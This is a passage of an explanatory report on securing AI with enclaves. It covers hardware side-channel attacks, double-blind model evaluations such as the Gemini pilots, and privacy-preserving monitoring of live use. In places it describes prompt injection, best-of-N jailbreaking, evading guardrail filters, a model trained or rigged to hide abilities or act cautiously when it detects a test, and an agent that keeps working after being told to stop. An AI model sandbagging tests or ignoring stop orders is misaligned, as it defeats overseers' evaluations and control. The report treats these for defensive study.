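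These flaws are serious, but manufacturers can usually fix them. AMD's updates raise the version number in the attestation, so the hospital's software can refuse any machine that lacks the fix. Until the update arrives, the notes are exposed to anyone who knows about the flaw, and an operator is better placed than most people to find it.

### Leaks from a working enclave

An enclave can leak information even if nobody has broken into it. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a *tokenizer* splits the text into words and parts of words and looks up a number for each one in a large table. The host cannot read this table inside the enclave. But because the enclave and the host share parts of the processor, the host can work out which entries the tokenizer is using. If the host knows the table's layout, it can use those entries to identify the words in the prompt.

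*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers prompts using software alone and affects three generations of Intel server processors. The attacker needs to watch each prompt only once. The recovered text had an average similarity to the original of 91.5% with Meta's Llama 3.2 model and 94.2% with Google's Gemma 3. Protecting the GPU doesn't prevent the attack, because it targets the tokenizer, which normally runs on the main processor.

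Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the remedy to the developers of the software inside the enclave, who can make its memory use look the same for every text. Hornetz and colleagues built such a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 and considered the slowdown acceptable. *OTRO* (2026) found that simple versions of this defence were too slow for live services and proposed another design. An auditor with access to the source code can check whether a service uses such a tokenizer, so the leak is easier to manage than an interposer. Hornetz and colleagues notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI of the leak in November 2025.

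A good security review can miss this problem if its scope excludes it. Google's assessment of Intel TDX 1.5 excluded attacks that leak patterns of memory access. AMD's *SNPeek* classifies similar leaks on AMD's chips as known and out of scope, although the company's Zen 5 processors have features that hide some of the signals.

The reply leaks information too. A chatbot usually sends its answer a little at a time, so the size and timing of the encrypted packets depend on the text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes Whisper Leak, in which McDonald and Bar Or used these patterns to infer a prompt's topic. The operator could do this, as could anyone else able to watch the hospital's internet connection. The enclave can't prevent it because the packets have already left. Sending replies in equal blocks at regular intervals would hide the pattern, but the doctor would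 wait longer for the first words.

Other customers can exploit a different kind of timing. To save computation, a service may keep its intermediate results for one prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The second reply then starts sooner, so a stranger can submit guesses at the hospital's text and time the replies. *Spill The Beans* (2025) reports that researchers have reconstructed parts of private prompts this way. WhatsApp's system avoids this risk because it keeps no intermediate results between requests.

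### Gaps in the measurement

A measurement covers only what the designers decided to hash. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing, heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. The omitted items can be small, such as a feature flag, an environment variable or a command-line option.

Suppose the hospital's assistant had an option, meant for engineers, that copied every request into a log. If the measurement did not cover that option, the operator could turn it on and the enclave's fingerprint would still match the one the auditor had approved. Gloria Z thinks gaps like this may be the most likely way for such systems to fail, because exploiting them doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

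Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, cite a lower-level gap in the start-up measurement. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe its hardware and can contain small programs. The measurement doesn't cover these tables, and Takekoshi and colleagues showed that a malicious host could use them to run its own code in the core of the virtual machine's operating system.

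The fix is to measure everything that can change what the software does. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI processing, puts its settings in a file and includes a commitment to that file in the measured start-up command. The first program to run enforces the settings, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. Auditors need to take similar care with model weights, because software often converts them to a more compact form as it loads them. A hash taken before that conversion may not identify the numbers the model uses.

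An attestation also does little to establish which machine the customer is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could divert a connection so that the customer checks a genuine server but encrypts the data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems. The flaw makes a single compromised machine more dangerous, because it can receive traffic meant for sound machines.

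### Bad software with a valid measurement

A program with a complete and valid measurement can still leak data. A log filter might let patients' names through, or a flaw in the operating system might let an intruder turn off the checks. If the model can use outside tools, a malicious instruction hidden in a document might cause it to send the notes elsewhere, an attack called *prompt injection*.

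An operator could also plant a bug deliberately. If a researcher found a bug that leaked an occasional request, it would look like carelessness, so publishing the source code deters this less than it deters an obvious back door.

The main defence is to give auditors less to inspect. Designers strip down the operating system, though they can't remove it completely because the GPU's driver needs one. Careful developers also list every outside library by its hash so that nobody can substitute an altered copy. Some code still goes unreviewed. Google's team, for example, could not examine one component of Intel TDX because its source code was unavailable. Routine neglect is another danger, since an attacker would start by looking for old software, revoked keys that still work and signature checks that don't.

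### The chip makers' keys

TEE.fail captured the signing key of an individual machine. Shen and Qin went deeper, without touching the hardware, in an attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Each of these chips holds a root secret and hashes it repeatedly to produce its signing key, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Hashes can't be reversed, so old firmware should not be able to produce the key for a newer version.

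Shen and Qin ran their own code on outdated firmware and extracted the root secret. An attacker with that secret can sign reports as any firmware version, so a hospital that insisted on the latest security update would receive a convincing but false report that the machine had it. AMD said in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw is in permanent code on the chip, which AMD cannot rewrite. A cautious hospital could have its software reject this generation of processors.

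All these keys depend on the manufacturer's own key. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each certify the keys of their chips, so anyone who could use a manufacturer's top-level key could sign reports for any software without owning a chip. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the technology to accept. A government might not have to steal the key, because it could order the company to use it. All three companies are American, which might worry an auditor in another country.

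A weak signature check can do as much damage as a stolen key. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Attackers could therefore load malicious microcode.

Apple's rule that two vendors must support each critical attestation limits what one dishonest or coerced manufacturer can do. Another idea is to derive a chip's identity from tiny random differences in its silicon, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to create a secret key and burn it into the chip.

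### Employee, company or state

How much these failures matter depends on who is trying to read the notes.

| What fails | Curious employee | Operator as a company | State | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Needs the server room and control of the host software | Easy in its own building | Can demand access or tamper with deliveries | A separate host; outside control of locks and cameras; new chips |
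| Secrecy of memory use, timing and traffic | Possible for an administrator | Easy | Possible, and for traffic needs only the network | Tokenizers that hide their memory use; equal-sized blocks; no shared working memory |
| Completeness of the measurement | Possible for an engineer who controls start-up settings | Easy until someone finds the gap | Through pressure on the operator | Measuring every setting; outside audits |
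| Honesty and quality of the software | Hard if colleagues review the code | Possible, but the log keeps the evidence | Through the operator or a supplier | Readable code; reproducible builds; small systems |
| Secrecy of signing keys | Possible on vulnerable chips | Possible on vulnerable chips | Strongest if it has power over the chip maker | Two vendors; lists of approved chips; open designs |

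Enclaves are most effective against curious employees. The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations for Project Lily only had to be assigned the work and read the text on a screen. To read a note inside an enclave, they would have had to control the host software and often physically open the server too.

A company that runs its own data centre already has both powers and unlimited time. A state can acquire both powers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access and tampering during delivery among the ways to install their board, and KU Leuven mentions government surveillance on the scale that Edward Snowden revealed.

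### Do enclaves only move the trust?

Sceptics say that an enclave replaces trust in the operator with trust in a chip maker whose designs are secret. Gloria Z, who broadly favours enclaves, agrees that this will be true until outsiders can inspect the hardware.

Moving trust from the operator to the chipmaker can still be worthwhile. Intel has little use for a patient's kidney results and would lose business if it helped someone steal them. Schneier says the benefit of enclaves is that they separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. This benefit shrinks when one company does two of these jobs, as Apple and Google have done.

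Defenders also argue that enclaves make cheating difficult and detectable. The difficulty comes from the number of people who would have to take part, any of whom might talk, since the parts for an attack cost only $159. A company that has only promised not to read conversations can break that promise with a database search, while one using an enclave must either put bad software in the public log or send technicians to tamper with servers.

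The log makes the first of these detectable. Tampering can be harder to detect. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and the DDRop attack restored the memory it had copied. One stolen key may also be enough to impersonate many machines. An auditor might catch that, because each chip's key is unique. If many users saved their attestations, as WhatsApp allows, a single chip that seemed to be serving a huge share of them would stand out. But someone would have to collect and compare the reports, and a careful cheat could target just one hospital. The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument when the operator keeps the machines in its own building, but enclaves protect content much better than a promise does against the operator's staff, or against an operator that rents from an independent host.

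Open hardware could answer part of the sceptics' complaint. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square produce open designs for security hardware, and some designs of this kind are already in products such as Chromebooks. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer how AMD protects the root secret because AMD publishes no documentation on it. They discovered that AMD had blocked reading the secret but not overwriting it. With an open design, outsiders could have looked for that mistake years earlier.

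A published design does not prove that the factory followed it, and manufacturing is still hard for outsiders to inspect. An open security component also would not stop an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory. Stopping one requires stronger memory encryption in the main processor, which means replacing the chips.

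## How can a model be tested when both sides keep their secrets?

An enclave normally protects a customer from the company that runs the machine, but a test of the hospital's assistant has to protect the auditor and the AI company from each other. The AI company sees the questions if the auditor tests through the assistant's ordinary interface, and it has to hand over the weights if the test runs on the auditor's own computers. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form just to keep a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) secret.

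Test questions can leak into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of such leaks. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that leaks inflate scores, more so in larger models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the questions could also deliberately train a model to hide an ability during the test.

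Both sides can give their secrets to a third party that runs the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a service in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, companies submit models, data owners submit original test sets, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. But a company that guards its best model from rivals and spies may not want a copy in a government laboratory. *TRUCE* (2024) describes replacing the third party with an enclave. The company and the auditor each encrypt their secret with the enclave's public key, and the test runs inside the enclave, where neither can look.

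### Two owners, one machine

In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program, check the attestation and send in their balances. Cryptographers call this kind of joint calculation on private inputs *secure multi-party computation*, and they can also do it without special hardware.

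A double-blind evaluation replaces the bank balances with a model and a set of test questions. Trask and colleagues use PySyft, an open-source library from OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the Dailymotion pilot. For the hospital's assistant, the test would go like this:

1. The AI company publishes a mock of its model, which accepts questions in the right format and returns made-up replies. The auditor can publish a mock of its test in the same way. Each side writes its real code against the other's mock.
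2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and pays for it. In return it gets one special power, which is to switch the machine off.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for an attestation, and each checks for itself that the machine has loaded the software it expects.
4. The company sends in its weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor sends in the questions and any code that marks the replies. Everything travels through encrypted channels that end inside the enclave.
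5. Each side reads the other's code, apart from any passages the owner has blacked out, and approves or rejects it. The code runs only if both approve.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases the agreed result, which could be a single score or the full replies. The two sides also decide beforehand whether one or both of them will receive it.
7. The enclave deletes whatever is left and shuts down.

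Without the mocks, the auditor would have to write a program for a model it had never seen. Mock data served the same purpose at Dailymotion. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the same use in an outside evaluation of an AI developer's training data.

### Code that the other side may not read

The millionaires could both read the whole program, but in a model test each side wants to hide some of its code. The company's code may reveal how it built the model, and the auditor's marking code may reveal what the test checks for. However, hidden code might copy the other side's secrets and send them out.

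Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret code being made of ordinary steps. A language model's code multiplies tables of numbers, adds them and passes the results on. The arrangement of these steps may be valuable, but the individual operations are publicly available in open-source libraries such as PyTorch. Outsiders can therefore check which operations only calculate and which can open a network connection.

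The two sides can agree on a list of harmless operations. The company shows the auditor most of its code and blacks out the sensitive part. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the blacked-out part uses only operations on the list, and the auditor receives an attested report of the check. The auditor learns that the hidden code can't send the questions anywhere, but not what the code calculates. The company gets the same assurance about the auditor's hidden marking code.

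This list limits where data can go, but the hidden code could still rig the test. A few lines of permitted arithmetic could detect that a question looks like a test and switch the model to more cautious answers. That code would send nothing out, but the score wouldn't reflect how the model normally behaves.

Secrets can also leak through the test results. If the auditor's hidden code can access the weights, it could copy some of them into the results file using only permitted operations. The company should therefore insist on a small result in a fixed format. The auditor's questions are at less risk as long as the company doesn't receive the results, because the company's code then has no output through which to leak the questions.

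An auditor may also want to change the test halfway through, for example to follow up a strange answer about kidney patients. A fixed list of approved programs makes this slow, since each change needs a new approval. *INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) divides the enclave's software in two. The analyst types commands into one part, which holds only placeholders for the data. The other part holds the real data, carries out the commands and blocks any output that breaks the owner's rules. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the session followed the rules without revealing the commands. The system added less than 5% to the running time when adjusting a language model, and less than 17% for data analysis. It is designed for analysts working on someone else's data, and an audit would need the same protection for the model's weights.

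Several parties' programs may also have to share one enclave. Cocos AI, an existing platform, lists the datasets and programs that will take part, and the attestation can cover that list. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises Cocos because the list doesn't specify which program may pass data to which, and adds rules for those exchanges that all the parties can verify.

### A rehearsal with public data

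OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, rehearsed a double-blind evaluation in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models. Five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the Institute's secret tests. The rehearsal used a secure enclave that combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

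Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, including moving the files in and the results out. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Some participants asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser, because the process showed them so much technical detail.

Beers and Toner show that a government body and an AI company can negotiate joint rules for a test and enforce them. The trial used only five rows of public data, however, so neither side had much reason to object to the rules. The researcher running the test could also see the model's full design, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model.

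### The Gemini pilots

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a leaked benchmark to an exam whose questions a student has already seen. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests with real secrets on both sides. Two pilots tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google does not release, and each had its own evaluator and prompts.

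In one pilot, the evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies. It used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which were designed to elicit hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, and help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. In the other pilot, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

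The AILuminate test ran on one rented machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel TDX processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went in and decrypted the replies after they came out, and its staff graded the replies. AVERI saw everything the model wrote, which gave it much more information than a score alone. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies in either pilot, and neither evaluator saw the weights.

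The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, describes in detail the method and equipment the partners used to test Gemini. It doesn't give the number of prompts, how long the tests took or the model's scores, so a reader can't learn from it how safe Gemini was.

The partners call the model "frontier-class", which is generous, because Flash-Lite is a lightweight member of the Gemini family and ran on one GPU. The largest models would need encrypted clusters of GPUs, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work. The 2024 team had already warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could leak details of the model.

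### What Google still controlled

*Double Blind Evals* reports three gaps. The plan for hidden code required Gemini to run entirely on operations from open-source libraries. Rewriting Google's own versions of these operations was too much engineering for the project, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, and the allow-list didn't cover all of it. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

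This is the most serious gap, because it removes the proof that the hidden code couldn't send the prompts out. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using the network. That precaution was sensible, but it doesn't prove that the hidden code never tried another route, so AVERI had to rely on the surrounding software to block any such attempt.

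Another gap was that the builds of the enclave's operating system aren't reproducible, because each one uses private signing keys. Google does publish the expected measurements for the operating system, its source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means evaluators have to trust Google more. The arrangement also weakens their argument that breaking an enclave takes collusion between two companies, because Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that confirmed the enclave was genuine. Google also controlled physical access to the machine, which the cheap attacks on Intel TDX require.

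The 2024 rehearsal was better designed in this respect. It ran in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so the company that supplied the model controlled neither the machine nor the check. Repeating the Gemini test in a rival's cloud would remove much of the dependence on Google, though Google would then have to trust the rival with its encrypted weights.

The pilots show that a large AI company will put a commercial model in a sealed machine with questions its staff can't read, and that the security, legal and engineering teams of several organisations can agree on how to do it. They also show a good defence against accidents, because an unread prompt is very unlikely to end up in a training set and Google's employees couldn't simply look the questions up in a log. They don't show that AVERI could have caught Google deliberately stealing the prompts. All five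 organisations also co-wrote the report, so no outside team has yet tried to break the arrangement.

Agreement between people was again the slowest part. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind testing more than limited computing power does.

### Linking the score to the model in use

The hospital also needs to know that its doctors are using the model the auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed at the University of Cambridge that covers both the test and this later check.

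The auditor loads the questions and marking code into an enclave, and the company loads the model. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. It then signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. When a doctor later uses the assistant, another enclave checks the model's hash and runs only if it matches the tested model's. The doctor receives the answer with a signed record that links it to the model, the question and the test result. If the answer was dangerous, the hospital could take that record to a regulator.

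The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same model without an enclave, both on ordinary processors and uncompressed on a GPU.

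| Set-up | Price per hour | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

At 1.84 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes more than three and a half minutes, compared with two seconds on the GPU. Most of the delay comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave slowed the four processor cores by only about a tenth. The enclave doubled the price mainly because it needed a larger machine.

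Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices give about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. That estimate may be too high, because others report much smaller slowdowns for the H100.

Compression is a bigger worry than price. The system lets a company test a compressed model and give customers the full one. A signed record proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but the two can still behave differently. In the prototype, the general knowledge score fell from 58.9% to 51.4% after compression, partly because the compressed model also had less room for text, while the rate of toxic replies hardly changed. A hospital would want the auditor to test the version its doctors use.

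The prototype also relied on Amazon for both the cloud and the security hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the weights and questions easier to steal, because each enclave holds a copy and a thief has to break into only one.

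### Tests with more than two parties

A real audit of the hospital's assistant might involve an AI company with the weights, an auditor with the questions and a medical college with its own marking rules. The hospital might add patient records. *Cove* (2026) points out that researchers have so far built a new protocol for each arrangement and worked out each time who has to trust what.

*Cove* treats each attested calculation as a building block. One block might check that the weights match a published hash, and another might run the test. Each block's output becomes the next block's input, and the attestations form a chain that every party can check. An auditor could then reuse most of last year's arrangement and replace only the part that changed, which might save lawyers and code reviewers some time.

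Cove's developers have published their code and run one complete example, a confidential benchmark on Intel TDX. They also show how the blocks could be used for a two-sided check of capabilities. The example runs on dstack, a system for moving programs between different makers' enclaves. *Dstack* (2025) describes how the system records changes to these programs through smart contracts, which are small programs on a blockchain, so that no company alone decides which version runs. The benchmark shows that the blocks work together, but it doesn't yet show that a company, an auditor and a hospital with competing interests would agree to use them.

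### A secret test can still be a bad one

An enclave can correctly run a flawed test. The attestation would still be valid if the auditor had written an ambiguous question about painkillers or marked a correct dose as dangerous. Other people find such mistakes in a public benchmark, but when the benchmark is secret, the company can't see the questions its model supposedly got wrong.

Grading alone can change a model's score substantially. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that what looks like the same evaluation can produce scores up to 20 percentage points apart. More than two dozen programs question models and grade their answers, and they don't all grade the same way. If an auditor also hides the program it uses, nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the model or the grading.

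Canada's industry department, ISED, argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should give enough information for people to understand and trust their results. An auditor can do a lot of this without revealing questions still in use, by publishing the number of questions, the topics and the marking rules, and by releasing questions when it retires them. A second group of doctors could mark the same replies in confidence, and the auditor could publish how often the two groups agreed.

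The number of questions matters because dangerous answers may be rare. Suppose 12 in every 10,000 of the assistant's answers about medication are dangerous. A test with 500 typical questions would find no dangerous answers about 55% of the time. The auditor can improve the odds of finding one by concentrating on difficult cases, such as patients with failing kidneys who take several other drugs, but choosing them takes medical knowledge rather than cryptography.

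A company can also choose which model to submit. Trask and colleagues mention an AI lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best score. The lab could do this without seeing any secret questions, so a double-blind test would allow it too if the company could take the test repeatedly and see each score. An auditor can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and publishing the score from each one.

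The sealed machine also leaves out much of what the hospital uses. The hospital's assistant may search the web or look up a patient's records, but a double-blind test has to block or restrict these connections. The auditor can put invented records into the enclave and see how the model handles them, but won't find out what happens when the live system retrieves the wrong patient's kidney results and the model gives a sensible answer based on them.

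## How can live use be monitored without staff reading it?

A double-blind test can't show what the hospital's assistant does with real patients, so someone also has to monitor its live use. The easiest way is to store the conversations and let staff read the suspicious ones.

Many hospitals, banks and law firms want zero data retention, which leaves no stored conversations for staff to read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version for eligible business customers in which software still checks each request as it passes through. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, but it keeps the results of those checks and can keep the text itself to comply with the law or combat misuse.

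### Misuse that shows only across conversations

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a separate conversation about remote access or which security tools can detect it. A student might ask any one of these questions, but a person who asks all of them could be preparing a cyberattack. Software that deletes each request after checking it can't compare the requests to find this pattern.

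Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that requests from someone using a hospital's stolen access key can also be hard to spot, because they look ordinary one at a time and stand out only against the hospital's usual traffic.

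AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, can also misbehave over many steps. OpenAI mentions an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. A monitor can detect this only if it has access to both the order to stop and what the agent did next.

These examples are all attacks, thefts or runaway agents. Neither company lists dangerous advice as something its new monitoring looks for, though a reply that tells a doctor to give ten times the right dose would usually be visible in a single conversation. The hospital's auditor is more worried about the assistant than about the doctors, so this monitoring would miss much of what the auditor wants to know.

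### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic decided it had to keep conversations with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. From 9 June 2026, it required every business using them to let it store prompts and replies for 30 days, even if the business had zero data retention for older models. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. The rule did not affect consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic exempted the latest version of Opus, a less capable model.

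By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If software flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Anthropic says a log records every access and the reviewers cannot alter it. Eligible customers can get audit logs of access to their own data, which gives them more than a promise. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless software has flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Flagged text can stay for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and Anthropic decides what to flag.

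In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called the rule essential for catching attacks that span many requests. Customers in regulized industries often accepted the argument but still couldn't use the models. A bank that let Anthropic hold its data would have had to notify its own customers and rework its contracts. Anthropic has also not shown that it needs 30 days specifically. Help Net Security points out that the company argues only for "a meaningful period of time".

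The rule also deterred the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside tester that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the private questions.

### Moving the logs to the customer

OpenAI announced a different approach, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. In both schemes, software looks for patterns across stored conversations without the company's staff reading them.

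| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's own cloud account, for 30 days | On the customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing the data, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
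| What the AI company receives | The full text, which approved staff can open after a flag | An alert without the content | A category and a severity |
| Who investigates a flag | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, though OpenAI decides whether to act |
| What falls outside | Models below the Fable and Mythos class | Consumer plans; features such as file storage | Consumer plans; images that may show child sexual abuse |

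The last exemption comes from American law, which requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps flagged images for its staff to review, even for customers with zero data retention.

An OpenAI customer can investigate an alert in its own records and share the relevant text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains how a customer reviews a flag, but not how the customer would contest a decision by Anthropic to restrict its account.

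Anthropic began rolling out an early version on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds something, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the underlying data. In September, the company had mentioned only flags to the customer. Some eligible businesses can meanwhile use Fable with zero data retention for internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this option.

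A hospital that signs up for Anthropic's scheme has to switch on customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review separately if it wants them. The scheme also doesn't cover some features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, if a programmer uploads a patient's file through the separate file-storage feature, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires. Anthropic warns customers not to expect its system to block such features. For patient data it recommends another arrangement, which follows the American health privacy law HIPAA and relies on encryption, access controls and logging instead of immediate deletion.

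OpenAI was testing its scheme in August with customers including Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It planned to start the rollout in September, and published a technical paper on the 22nd of that month. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design in OpenAI's paper, in which each review can release only a signal of limited size from a list fixed in advance. The summary describes the system as reviewing individual prompts and replies, which is narrower than the monitoring across conversations that OpenAI announced in August, but the wording may just be loose.

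Shiina and colleagues add that the total leakage from repeated reviews remains an open problem. If each signal can take one of 16 values, it carries up to 4 bits of information, so a thousand reviews could release up to 4,000 bits, enough for 500 characters of a patient's note. An honest monitor would release far less, but a dishonest operator that could change the categories might piece together a note by asking about it repeatedly.

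Even if staff can't read the stored text, the company's software still has access to it. The software has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored and whoever holds the keys. Both schemes also protect only the stored copy, not the text the model is processing. In a separate effort, OpenAI was testing "private inference" with a few customers in November. This would hide prompts and replies from the company even during processing.

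### No independent auditor

Wells Fargo's head of security, Munish Kumar Sharma, said that under the bank's arrangement with Anthropic, the bank keeps custody of its data and Anthropic operates the detection. That suits a bank worried about hackers, since the bank knows its own staff and Anthropic knows what attacks on its models look like.

But neither is independent. The AI company decides what counts as misuse, writes the detection software, receives the alerts and chooses how to respond. This means the company is monitoring itself if its own model is at fault, while only the customer's staff can read the evidence if the customer is at fault. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither company had disclosed its detailed criteria or published an independent audit of its design.

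Before relying on such a system, the hospital's auditor would have to read the detection rules, probably in confidence because attackers could use them to avoid detection. The auditor would then need evidence that the software scanning the conversations uses those rules, and would have to receive the totals directly from it, so that the company could not leave out unfavorable ones. The auditor could plant invented conversations containing dangerous doses to measure how many the monitor misses. The company would also have to agree to include rules that detect bad advice from its own system.

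The hospital could do some of this without the company's help by keeping its own copy of every prompt and reply and letting the auditor's software scan them for dangerous doses. This would cover only one hospital, so to check the assistant's answers about all patients, an auditor would need the same access from every customer of the company.

### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case of a developer who advertises a safety filter, or *guardrail*, but doesn't use it. The proposed system runs the filter in an enclave and gives the user evidence with each reply that the filter ran.

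The developer first loads an open-source program that contains the filter, and the enclave measures this program. The developer then loads its own agent, which stays private and can communicate with users only through the program. For each reply, the enclave signs an attestation that contains the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. If the measurement matches the public code and the hash matches the conversation, the program handled that reply.

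Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They made 210 attempts to alter the filter's code, the attestation or the reply, and the check caught all of them. Running the filter and producing a reply took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and signing each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The computer cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for the ordinary one, mainly because the enclave needed much more memory.

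The filters made many mistakes. One, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe text in the same experiments, and 41% of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. The filter also ran on an outside company's servers, so the attestation showed that the program had used the filter but not what happened on those servers. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source filter and design replies that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

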